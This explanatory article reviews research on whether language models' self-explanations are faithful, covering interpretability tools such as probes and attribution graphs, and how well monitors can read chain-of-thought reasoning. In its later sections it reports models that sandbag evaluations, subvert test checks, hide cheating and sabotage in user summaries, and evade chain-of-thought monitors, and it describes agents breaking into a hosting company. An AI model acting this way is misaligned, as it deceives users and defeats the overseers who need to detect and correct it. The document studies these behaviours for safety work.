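| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

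In every model family, a model's own explanations helped observers predict its decisions better than another model's explanations did, and Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But the other model's explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Observers apparently benefited mostly from a sensible account of why *any* model might give that answer, which is useful for prediction but isn't strong evidence that models know how they reached their own decisions.

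Some explanations did much worse than the averages suggest. For about 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men despite that principle.

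Some errors are unavoidable because the models are inconsistent. Even an observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have achieved a gain of only 77.8%. The model's explanations produced a gain of 35.6%, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations help people as well, although how much depended on the observer and on how the researchers built the altered questions. Observers tended to assume that the model would repeat its original answer. Explanations reduced this tendency, especially when the original answer was wrong, so part of the benefit may come from prompting observers to consider that the answer could change.

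### Rewarding reasoning that predicts

If a test can score explanations, a developer can also train a model to do better on it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this with the chain of thought. Most of their experiments used cues like those in hint tests:

1. The model answers a question that contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion.
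2. An observer model reads the reasoning and predicts the model's answer to the same question without the cue.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence correctly, with up to ten attempts to make the observer's prediction right.
4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the unsuccessful reasoning less likely, and the process repeats.

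The method rewards reasoning that mentions a cue's influence if the cue changed the answer, and that attributes no influence to a cue that made no difference. It doesn't penalise the model for deferring to the professor. Reasoning gets extra weight when it corrects a prediction the observer would have got wrong from the answer alone.

Hase and Potts trained gpt-oss-120b and three Qwen3 models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. The tasks were two-option questions on general knowledge, logical entailment, ethics and law. For cues, they scored the observer by

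$$\text{G-mean}=\sqrt{\text{share of influenced answers detected}\times(1-\text{false alarm rate})}$$

The G-mean of gpt-oss-120b rose by 31 to 48 points on the entailment, ethics and law questions. The result for the largest Qwen3 model on general knowledge questions depended on whether the cue was an argument for or against an answer.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Cue for an answer | 34% | 72% |
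| Cue against an answer | 53% | 57% |

With no false alarms, a rise from 34% to 72% would mean detecting 52% of the influenced answers instead of 12%. The improvement carried over to cues not in the training data. In a separate experiment, a smaller model trained only on general knowledge also improved by 28 to 47 points on three other sets of questions, including medical exams. But even training directly on cues against an answer hardly helped. Hase and Potts suspect this reflects language models' known difficulty with negation.

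They also trained models on more general changes, such as asking a similar question about something else. The observer's accuracy rose by only about two points. On the law questions and one of the two ethics sets, it rose because the models' answers had become easier to predict even without the reasoning. Accuracy didn't improve on general knowledge. Training on cues didn't transfer to these general changes, or vice versa.

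Karvonen and colleagues take the contrast between 35 points and 2 as a sign that results on hints may overstate how well a method works in general. The warning is reasonable, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the first is a G-mean and the second is an accuracy. Another experiment by Hase and Potts suggests a reason for the difference. When they put the cue only in the altered question, the model hadn't seen it and had to guess which cue to discuss. A model may also not know what it needs to explain when the changes are general.

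Karvonen and colleagues avoid this guessing by asking a model whether a specific edit to the prompt would have changed its behaviour. They train the model on the measured results. The trained models improved on new cases, prompts from a different source and hint tests, none of which were in the training data. But the answer is only "yes" or "no", and anyone able to make the edit could run the edited prompt instead. Open-ended explanations could reveal a cause the reader hadn't thought of, but training the models to write them gave weaker and mixed results.

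### When decisions change to fit explanations

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for making consistency a general goal of training. Developers usually score each answer separately, so a model can describe itself well in one conversation and behave differently in another. The proposal is to score related answers together, by training the model to increase the average of

$$\phi(x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2)$$

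where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are its answers to two related inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $\phi$ is higher when the answers are consistent. One of the answers can be the model's description of its own behaviour.

A developer can fix a mismatch between a system's explanations and its decisions by changing either one. Suppose a system refuses loans because of the applicant's postcode but writes that it refused because of income. The developer could make it cite the postcode, which would expose an unfair rule, or make it judge applicants by income, which would make the old explanation true. Either change would raise the observer's accuracy, so the simulation score alone can't show which one the developer made.

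In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) had a model write rules describing how it handles sensitive requests. Training the model to write rules that matched its behaviour raised another model's success at predicting refusals from 36% to 92%. Training its behaviour to match the rules reduced failures on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5%, without many more refusals of harmless requests.

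A model trained this way may have changed its decisions to fit its explanations, rather than learned to explain its decisions. This isn't necessarily a fault for future decisions, because people generally want an institution to follow the rules it announces. If an applicant raises her income to 35,000 because of the letter, she should get the loan.

Retraining a system to match its explanation is a problem if the explanation is supposed to account for an earlier decision. If a lender's system refused someone in March because of their postcode, but the refusal letter gave income as the reason, retraining the system in April to judge by income doesn't make the letter true. Retraining is also a problem if the new rule is worse. *Self-CTRL* gives the example of a model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". Its behaviour would be predictable, but it would refuse harmless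 questions and answer dangerous ones. A lender's model could likewise become easier to explain by ignoring relevant details of an applicant's finances.

Training meant only to improve explanations can also change decisions. Hase and Potts note that reasoning can correct the observer only if the observer would otherwise be wrong, which usually happens when a cue has changed the answer. Rewarding such corrections therefore also rewards being influenced by cues. They chose a weight for this reward that kept the influence roughly constant in the larger models, and warn that a higher weight can increase it. A lender's model, for example, could come to rely on the postcode more often because it was rewarded for disclosing this.

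A developer can run the same applications before and after training and compare both the decisions and the explanations. If the decisions change, the explanations need to change with them. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trains a model on explanations of its original behaviour, then tests whether its new explanations fit that behaviour or its current behaviour. According to the paper's full title, the explanations track the change, which would ease the worry that a model might keep giving an outdated description of itself.

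*Position* also considers the risk that training for consistency gives a model a more stable picture of itself, which could help it recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. Pres and colleagues reply that a model trained to describe itself accurately might report that it intends to deceive. But Mayne and colleagues still consider it an open question whether explanations that are faithful when a model has no reason to mislead stay faithful when it has one.

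## Checking an explanation against the model's internal computation

An explanation can predict every answer a model gives and still be wrong about how the model produces those answers. If a model adds correctly and its explanation is that it carries the one, an observer who believes the explanation will predict every total, even if the model uses a different method. Checking the explanation requires white-box access, because the evidence is in the numbers the network computes between the prompt and the answer.

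A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes an input. At each layer, the network holds a list of these numbers for each token, often several thousand, and the layer adds its results to the values in that list. Researchers can read information from the activations with a probe, change them in an intervention, or trace their influence in an attribution graph.

### Three tools

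A probe is a small statistical model that takes in activations and gives out an estimate of one variable. To build one, a researcher runs the network on many prompts where the variable is already known, such as loan applications from inside and outside a certain postcode, and saves the activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, is a logistic regression with activations in place of factors:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b+w\cdot h$$

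Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer and token, $p$ is the probability that the application comes from that postcode, and the researcher fits $w$ and $b$ to the saved examples. If the probe is accurate on new applications, the activations contain the postcode. We should expect this because the postcode appears in the application, but it may still have no effect on the decision.

An intervention tests for an effect. It takes in a prompt and a change to some activations, and gives out the model's new answer. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on an application $x$ and on a copy $x'$ with a different postcode, then overwrites the activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ in the first run with those from the second:

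$$h_{\ell,t}(x)\leftarrow h_{\ell,t}(x')$$

The remaining layers then run as usual. If the probability of refusal rises from 30% to 60%, those activations carry information about the postcode that affects the decision.

Both tools require the researcher to decide what to look for. An attribution graph takes in a prompt and one token of the answer, and gives out a diagram of the steps between them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how they build one at Anthropic. Single artificial neurons tend to serve many unrelated purposes, so the researchers first train a substitute for part of the network. It consists of "features", of which only a hundred or so are active at any token. People label the features by looking at the text that activates them. The total input to feature $t$ is

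$$z_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of an earlier feature $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. Each term is a contribution, just as in a logistic score, and the comparison case is an inactive feature. The graph also has "error nodes" for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce. The software then removes the least influential features, which typically cuts their number by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

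The graph describes a substitute, so it only suggests how the original model works. The researchers test the suggestion by intervening on the original. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to Sacramento.

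A graph can also show how a model weighed evidence. In another prompt, a woman 30 weeks pregnant had severe abdominal pain, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and raised liver enzymes. The model had to choose one more symptom to ask about, and it chose visual disturbances. The graph contained features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy not named in the prompt. The pregnancy was by far the strongest input to these features, followed by the blood pressure and then the other findings. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely question became one about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem. This comes close to reading directly how much weight the model gave each finding, but it was a textbook case. In a less clear-cut case, the inputs to a leading diagnosis were hard to identify.

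### Carrying the one

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. The graph splits into two parallel routes that together give 95. One is approximate and ends in a feature for sums near 92. The other deals only with the last digits, where a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers found the same two routes in this longer conversation as when they gave the model only the sum. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

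The model's account is partly right, because the model does combine the 6 and the 9 in a separate step. The evidence for that step is good. The researchers mapped how such features respond to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found that the last-digit feature is also active outside arithmetic. The model uses it to complete the year in a citation of the journal *Polymer*, where the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal began ends in 9. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The evidence that the model doesn't carry is weaker, because a graph that leaves out part of the computation could have missed the carrying.

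### Working backwards from a suggested answer

In the second case, the misleading explanation came before the answer. The problem included multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4 by hand. Claude 3.5 Haiku can't calculate this cosine directly. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied by 5 and arrived at 4. According to the graph, it got the 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5, the reverse of the steps it wrote. A rough check of the text might not have caught this, because 0.8 is close to the true value, which is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians.

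Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers varied the user's suggested answer, the model's derivation consistently ended at that answer. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model always reached the correct answer, despite some second-guessing.

A hint test, which varies the suggestion and needs only black-box access, would have shown that the answer depended on the suggestion. The graph also shows how the suggestion entered the derivation. It doesn't show why the model used the suggestion at all. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they had a clear guess about what they would find.

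The researchers also had a good idea of what to look for in a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the scoring systems used to train chatbots. That training had also penalised the model for mentioning the flaws, so asking it for its reasons would have helped little. When asked for a poem, for example, the model tended to add a rhyme about the task afterwards. Suppressing the features related to the flaws cut the probability of this addition from about 48% to 12%.

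### When the answer is settled early

A derivation can also mislead readers about *when* the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final choice from its activations at any point in its reasoning. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science problems.

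At each point, they compared the probe with two other methods. In the first, forced answering, they cut off the reasoning and made the model choose an answer. In the second, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far and reported which answer, if any, the model had committed to. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were already quite accurate at the start of the reasoning, and Gemini reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance.

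Boppana and colleagues measured how much accuracy each method gained with each further 5% of the reasoning, then averaged the difference between the reader's gain and the other method's. An average near zero means that the text and the internal evidence improved together.

| | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
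| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The difference between easy and hard questions is very large for DeepSeek-R1 and smaller for GPT-OSS. Some of the gap between the probe and the reader on easy questions may come from the instructions, because the reader could decline to answer while the probe always had to choose.

In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux responses, the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's final answer a probability of at least 90% from the first step to the last. In one of them, about the phrase "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's estimate stayed the same. In another response, to a Python question, the probe reached 90% for one option, but the model then took into account that the question concerned a newer version of the language and changed its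 answer. A high probability from the probe therefore doesn't always mean that the decision is final.

Usually, though, the later reasoning added little. Stopping as soon as the probe was 95% confident and using its answer saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved half the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy.

Expressions of doubt partly reflected internal uncertainty. Reconsiderations, backtracking and sudden realisations made up 2.0% of steps in the 215 confident responses and 4.5% in the rest. It is unclear whether the text or the internal change came first, because the order differed between the two models and depended on how the researchers defined a change.

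When a decision is easy for the model, these results give a loan officer reason to doubt that a long comparison of reasons for and against an application means approval was a real possibility. The stated reasons could still be the true ones, since post-hoc reasoning can be faithful, but the probe detects only the answer, not which facts produced it.

### Training a model to explain its internals

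Using probes and graphs requires specialists. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried training language models to predict the results of such tools. They also tested what they call the privileged access hypothesis, that a model can learn to explain its own computations better than another model can learn to explain them.

In one task, the explaining model receives a feature as a list of numbers and must describe the text that activates it, for example "city names". In another, it predicts how patching an activation would change the answer to a factual prompt. In the third, it predicts how the answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint. The researchers obtained the correct answers by running the tools or experiments on the original model. That model stayed fixed while a copy was trained to explain it, so "self-explanation"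 here means the copy's explanation of the original.

The table shows how often the predictions about Qwen3-8B were completely right.

| Explaining model | Effect of a patch | Effect of a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Without training, Qwen predicted that the hint made a difference only 8.6% of the time, although the hint did make a difference in about half the cases. Training clearly helped, and a copy of Qwen learned more than Llama did. But the copy could do the hint task by answering the question again without the hint. This method wouldn't require any information about the original's internals, and it would work better for the copy than for Llama because the copy shares the original's knowledge and mistakes.

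The feature descriptions are a better test of access to internals. The original model was Llama-3.1-8B, and another language model scored how closely each description matched a reference label. The trained copy scored 76.2 out of 100 and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 when the researchers first fitted a conversion between its activations and the original's. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier relative of the original, scored 77.0. Li and colleagues think the score depends on how similar the explaining model's activations are to the original's. If so, an auditor could get much the same explanations from a close relative of the model as from the model itself.

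The reference labels are also imperfect. They scored 43.3 on a test of how well a description predicts a feature's activity, while the trained copy's descriptions scored 45.1. Li and colleagues advise always checking such explanations against more rigorous techniques when the stakes are high.

### Which internal content a model can report

Some of a model's activations may be easier for it to describe than others. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations that it can put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations affects the last layer, at the same token and all later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

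$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Multiplying a set of activations by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual final step gives a ranked list of words that those activations tend to make the model write, now or later. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens. The J-space is the part of the activations that a small number of these words can account for. It never made up more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

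When the model had to think of a sport and name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. Replacing the "Soccer" component with the one for "Rugby" changed the answer to "Rugby". The researchers then split the activations for various concepts into a part inside the J-space, which accounted for 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5% of trials, and in none when the researchers kept the J-space from changing in response.

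Further experiments distinguished what the model could report from what it used. The researchers gave the model passages in various languages and swapped the language's name in the J-space, for instance "Spanish" for "French".

| Task with a Spanish passage | Result after the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language | "French" |
| Name a famous author in that language | Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez |
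| Continue the passage | Still fluent Spanish |
| Detect an inserted French sentence | Still detects it |

The lens showed "Spanish" during all four tasks, but changing it affected only the first two. The pattern was similar across eight passages. The model must also have represented the language somewhere else and used that representation to continue the text. The lens showed nothing about the length of a line while the model used that length to decide where to break the next line. When the researchers asked for the length, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered 46. A swap changed the answer to 65.

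So a model can answer a question about a factor using a different representation from the one that guides its behaviour. Normally the two agree, but after the swap the model would name French and continue in Spanish. If a lender's model handled postcodes in the same automatic way, its statements about postcodes could become wrong without any change in its decisions. Anthropic notes in its summary of the work that the J-space isn't involved in most of what a language model does, so a loan decision might not appear there.

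In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report that while they were commenting on the work, the Anthropic team was still developing it, partly in response to their questions. Their scrutiny is useful, but the experiments are still the company's own.

### What the tools can't yet establish

No current tool covers the whole computation. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Ameisen and colleagues tested a smaller model and found that, after they excluded the easiest prompts, the substitute network's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the rest. In one graph they present as representative, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt and the rest to error nodes.

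The graphs also take as given the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. They show what information was moved but not why. When Ameisen and colleagues asked a model in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt. It didn't show how the model had picked out 1945. With a choice between "(A) approve" and "(B) refuse", a graph could easily trace the answer to its letter in the same way, without showing how the model chose it. The graphs also normally leave out inactive features, even when a decision depends on those features having been switched off.

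Different tools can give different results on the same activations. In Boppana and colleagues' study, linear probes did little better than chance, while probes that combined activations from many tokens could decode the final answer. A researcher using only linear probes might have concluded that the model hadn't yet chosen an answer. According to Gurnee and colleagues, an older method, the tuned lens, tends to skip the intermediate steps and show the output. When Ameisen and colleagues applied two versions of the attribution graph to a prompt about capital cities, one produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the other put them all in the first layer.

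An intervention is the best available check on whether the model used something that a probe or lens can read, but a negative result is hard to interpret. The Dallas graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so, as with the "or" rule, suppressing an intermediate step might leave the answer unchanged even though the model normally uses that step. A positive result can also mislead, because researchers often push activations to values that the model wouldn't produce on its own. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original activity, which is a larger change than switching them off.

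## What a reviewer gains or loses by reading the reasoning

Few reviewers can inspect a model's activations. A reviewer at a bank or a regulator is more likely to have a log of what the system did and perhaps its chain of thought, which may omit a factor that changed the decision. A monitor is a person or model that reads another system's actions or reasoning to judge its conduct. Even an incomplete chain of thought is useful evidence if the monitor judges better with it than from the actions and outputs alone.

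*Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of a system's actions, such as whether they are harmful. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the system, since even a perfectly faithful account in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French.

Reasoning can be monitorable without being complete. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication and never writes down that 2 × 2 = 4. Any monitor that knows this step can follow the rest. Similarly, a lender's model might write "two missed payments, so refuse" without stating the lender's limit, and a reviewer who knows the limit would lose nothing. But if the model relied on the applicant's postcode and didn't mention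 it, the reviewer would have no way to fill it in.

### Three kinds of test

To score a monitor, researchers need cases where they already know the right verdict. Guan and colleagues obtain them in three ways.

Intervention tests are hint tests in which a monitor must judge whether the added text influenced the model. In one test, a model answers cybersecurity questions, sometimes after a warning that it won't be deployed if it has advanced cybersecurity knowledge. The monitor must detect whether the model is getting answers wrong on purpose. The researchers tell the monitor that the model saw the warning even when it didn't, so the two conditions differ only in what the model produced. A single wrong answer may be an honest mistake, so these tests rely on rates over many runs.

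Process tests use problems that can be solved in only a few ways. If a mathematics problem requires the Chinese remainder theorem and the model answers it correctly, the monitor should find signs of the theorem in what the model wrote. The test is weaker when the model may have memorised the answer.

In outcome-property tests, the result shows what the model did. For example, researchers give a model an impossible programming task with automatic checks. If its program passes, the model must have subverted the checks, and the monitor should find evidence that it decided to do so.

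### The score

For each test, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without it that the monitor leaves alone. Guan and colleagues multiply them:

$$\text{score}=\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR}$$

This is the square of the G-mean that Hase and Potts used. A monitor that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25.

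A more common measure, F1, combines the TPR with the share of flags that are correct. Its value depends on how often the property occurs, so it is a poor way to compare two models that misbehave at different rates. These invented cases show the problem.

| | TPR | TNR | F1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything, 90% of cases are violations | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Good monitor, 50% are violations | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
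| Same monitor, 1% are violations | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.98 |

However, the score doesn't show how likely a flag is to be correct. In the last row, half of the flags are false alarms because violations are so rare. A reviewer who has to investigate each flag also needs to know what share of them are false alarms.

### Length, size and training

Guan and colleagues gave the monitor, usually GPT-5 Thinking, either the chain of thought alone, the actions and final answer alone, or everything. The monitor did much better with the chain of thought alone than with the actions and final answer alone at every level of reasoning effort, and it generally did best with everything. Seeing the reasoning should matter even more for a lending model whose only action is the word "refuse" than for an agent, whose tool calls a reviewer can also inspect.

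Scores tended to rise as the models reasoned longer. When the reasoning was short, monitors often failed to detect the property. Because the researchers varied the effort setting within each model, differences between models don't explain the trend.

A developer can replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. Guan and colleagues found that the smaller model could match the larger one's performance and be easier to monitor, but it needed more computation. They call this extra computation a monitorability tax. Monitoring also improved when they let a weak monitor reason for longer, and when they asked the model follow-up questions and showed the monitor the model's reasoning about them.

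Further reinforcement learning did not materially reduce the scores. The scores did fall when the researchers deliberately trained models to obscure their reasoning, so the tests can detect at least crude damage. OpenAI's models tended to score higher than other companies' models on the tests that didn't involve tools. But OpenAI designed the tests and supplied the monitor, which may be better at reading text from its own family of models.

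### A decline that came from noise

Guan and colleagues explained in April 2026 that an artefact made monitorability seem to fall during reinforcement learning in one of the intervention tests. OpenAI released most of the datasets and the scoring code at the same time.

For each question, they run the model 30 times with the added text and 30 times without it, then estimate the effect as

$$\widehat{TE}=\hat p_1-\hat p_0$$

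where $\hat p_1$ and $\hat p_0$ are the shares of runs that show the behaviour with and without the text. Suppose a model gets a question wrong half the time in both conditions. The true effect is zero, but with 30 runs each, the two shares will typically differ by about 13 percentage points by chance. The original study kept every question with a positive difference. As training went on, the model mostly stopped getting answers wrong on purpose, so more and more of those questions were noise. The monitor then lost marks for failing to find an intention that didn't exist.

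The revised method uses 18 of the 30 runs in each condition to select questions whose effect is at least 1.96 times its standard error, and calculates the score from the other 12. It needs separate runs because some questions pass even a stricter threshold partly by luck, and the runs used to select them would overstate their effects. From about training step 600, fewer than 10% of the questions qualify, so the method can't produce a reliable score. The correction removes that test's evidence of a decline in monitorability, but it can't show that monitorability stayed the same.

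### When the reasoning made a monitor worse

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a case in which a monitor missed more violations when it could read the full chain of thought. GPT-6.2 Astra was monitoring GPT-6 Astra in a security simulation that involved no real systems. Exame (2026), a Brazilian magazine, described the test a week after OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The last column assumes a true negative rate of 0.90 because Exame doesn't give the actual rate.

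| What the monitor read | Violations missed | Score if TNR is 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Record of actions | 19% | 0.73 |
| Record of actions and full reasoning | 51% | 0.44 |

Reading the reasoning may also have reduced false alarms, for instance by making the monitor more reluctant to flag anything, but that could hardly make up for the misses. Even with no false alarms, the monitor that read the reasoning would score only 0.49, and it would match the other monitor only if that one wrongly flagged about 40% of innocent records.

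According to Exame, OpenAI's card doesn't state how many records the comparison used. If the monitor judged the same violations once in each condition, there were at least 37 violations, because no smaller number gives both 19% and 51% after rounding. With 37, the 32-point gap would be uncertain by about 20 points either way. So the direction of the result is probably not due to chance, unless many records were near copies of one another.

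The card doesn't explain why the monitor did worse either. An ideal monitor would never do worse with more to read, since it could ignore the extra text. The result therefore reveals a weakness in this monitor as well as something about Astra's reasoning. Exame suggests that a plausible explanation can lead a monitor to accept an action it should investigate. The people in Palod and colleagues' experiment likewise accepted more answers when they saw an argument for them. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports on research that points to a similar danger.

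The institute warns that models from the same family may have the same blind spots. Shared blind spots can't be the whole explanation, because the monitor came from the same family in both conditions, but GPT-6.2 Astra might accept a justification because it would have written a similar one. A monitor from another company would help test this, but OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning. The institute says this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

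A developer could run both monitors and flag whatever either one flags. With the rates above, the combination would miss at most 19% of violations, but false alarms could rise to 20%. Its score would be between 0.65 and 0.90, depending on whether the reasoning helps catch violations that the actions alone don't reveal.

### When the reasoning helped

The same institute had found the opposite with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the news site Forkast, monitors that saw only Sol's actions were significantly less reliable than monitors that read its reasoning. Sol often omitted or played down its cheating in the summaries it gave users, but called it cheating in its chain of thought. In 76% of the runs in which it actively continued sabotage, it reasoned about the sabotage without disclosing it.

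These results are compatible. A monitor has much less to work out when the chain of thought labels a strategy as cheating, but a justification in the chain of thought can mislead it. The tests also differed in other ways, so the change of model may not be the only reason the results differ.

Investigators can also use the reasoning after an incident. In 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led one of the independent investigations, wrote that the investigation would have been much harder without the agents' chains of thought (reported in Infobae, *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana*, 2026). An investigator who already knows something went wrong has less reason to be reassured by an innocent-sounding justification in the reasoning.

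Some properties hardly show in a system's actions. In a November 2026 study, OpenAI checked how often six of its models wrote that they suspected they were in a test. Exame reports rates of 57% to 83.7% on one evaluation, depending on the model, and 4.6% to 23.5% in real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. A reviewer who didn't read the reasoning would miss this warning that test results may not carry over to ordinary use. But a model can suspect a test without writing it down, so a low rate is weaker evidence than a high one.

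### Less informative reasoning in newer models

In 2025, Guan and colleagues saw no particular reason for worry in their trends. In September 2026, however, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When researchers instructed Astra to underperform on evaluations, it could do so without detection. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text. The UK institute's review also found Astra more opaque than its predecessors, according to The Stack.

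This decline complicates other safety results. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra produced about half as many serious misconduct flags as Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 programming tasks. If *V* of *N* tasks contain a violation, the expected number of flags is

$$V\times\text{TPR}+(N-V)\times(1-\text{TNR})$$

Suppose there are no false alarms and each model commits 100 violations. A monitor that catches 80 of Sol's and 40 of Astra's would still report half as many for Astra. Astra may well behave better, but a reviewer can conclude this from the flags only if the monitor catches about the same share of each model's violations.

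OpenAI also measures controllability, the share of attempts in which a model follows an instruction about how to write its chain of thought. For example, the model may have to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. A low rate is reassuring because a model that can't follow such instructions probably can't disguise its reasoning either. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Financial Express gives these rates:

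| | Instructions followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Older models can have high rates too. In a March 2026 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, reached 36.1%, while most models stayed below 10%, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*.

### Possible causes

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), a November study from OpenAI, looks at how the way developers build and train models affects monitorability. It uses two indirect measures: controllability and no-CoT capability (what a model can do without writing any reasoning). The second matters because Korbak and colleagues argue that a model has to write out some of its working only when a task is too hard for a single pass.

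Better text prediction during pretraining, the first stage of training, improved no-CoT capability, which is what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Some changes to the architecture also improved it. Researchers measure text prediction by perplexity, which reflects how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could increase controllability. Pachocki concludes that reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

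The finding on reinforcement learning is surprising, because the March study found that such training reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten. The effect may depend on the type of training or the model. If so, a result from one generation of models is a poor guide to the next. The November finding doesn't directly contradict that of Guan and colleagues, who measured how well monitors performed, because the November study used indirect measures. Inc. Russia reports that, in separate tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding detection. The evidence that Astra's monitorability declined is therefore stronger than the evidence about what caused the decline.

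Rewarding or penalising the reasoning itself is another possible cause, because a model could learn to write whatever scores well. OpenAI found that it had accidentally done this with some models and concluded that the effect was probably not substantial. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer writes that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have added.

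The trend has continued since GPT-6 Astra. In a summary of the GPT-6.2 results quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra did in some tests.

### Training for informative reasoning

Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The reward is based on mutual information,

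$$I(C;A)=H(A)-H(A\mid C)$$

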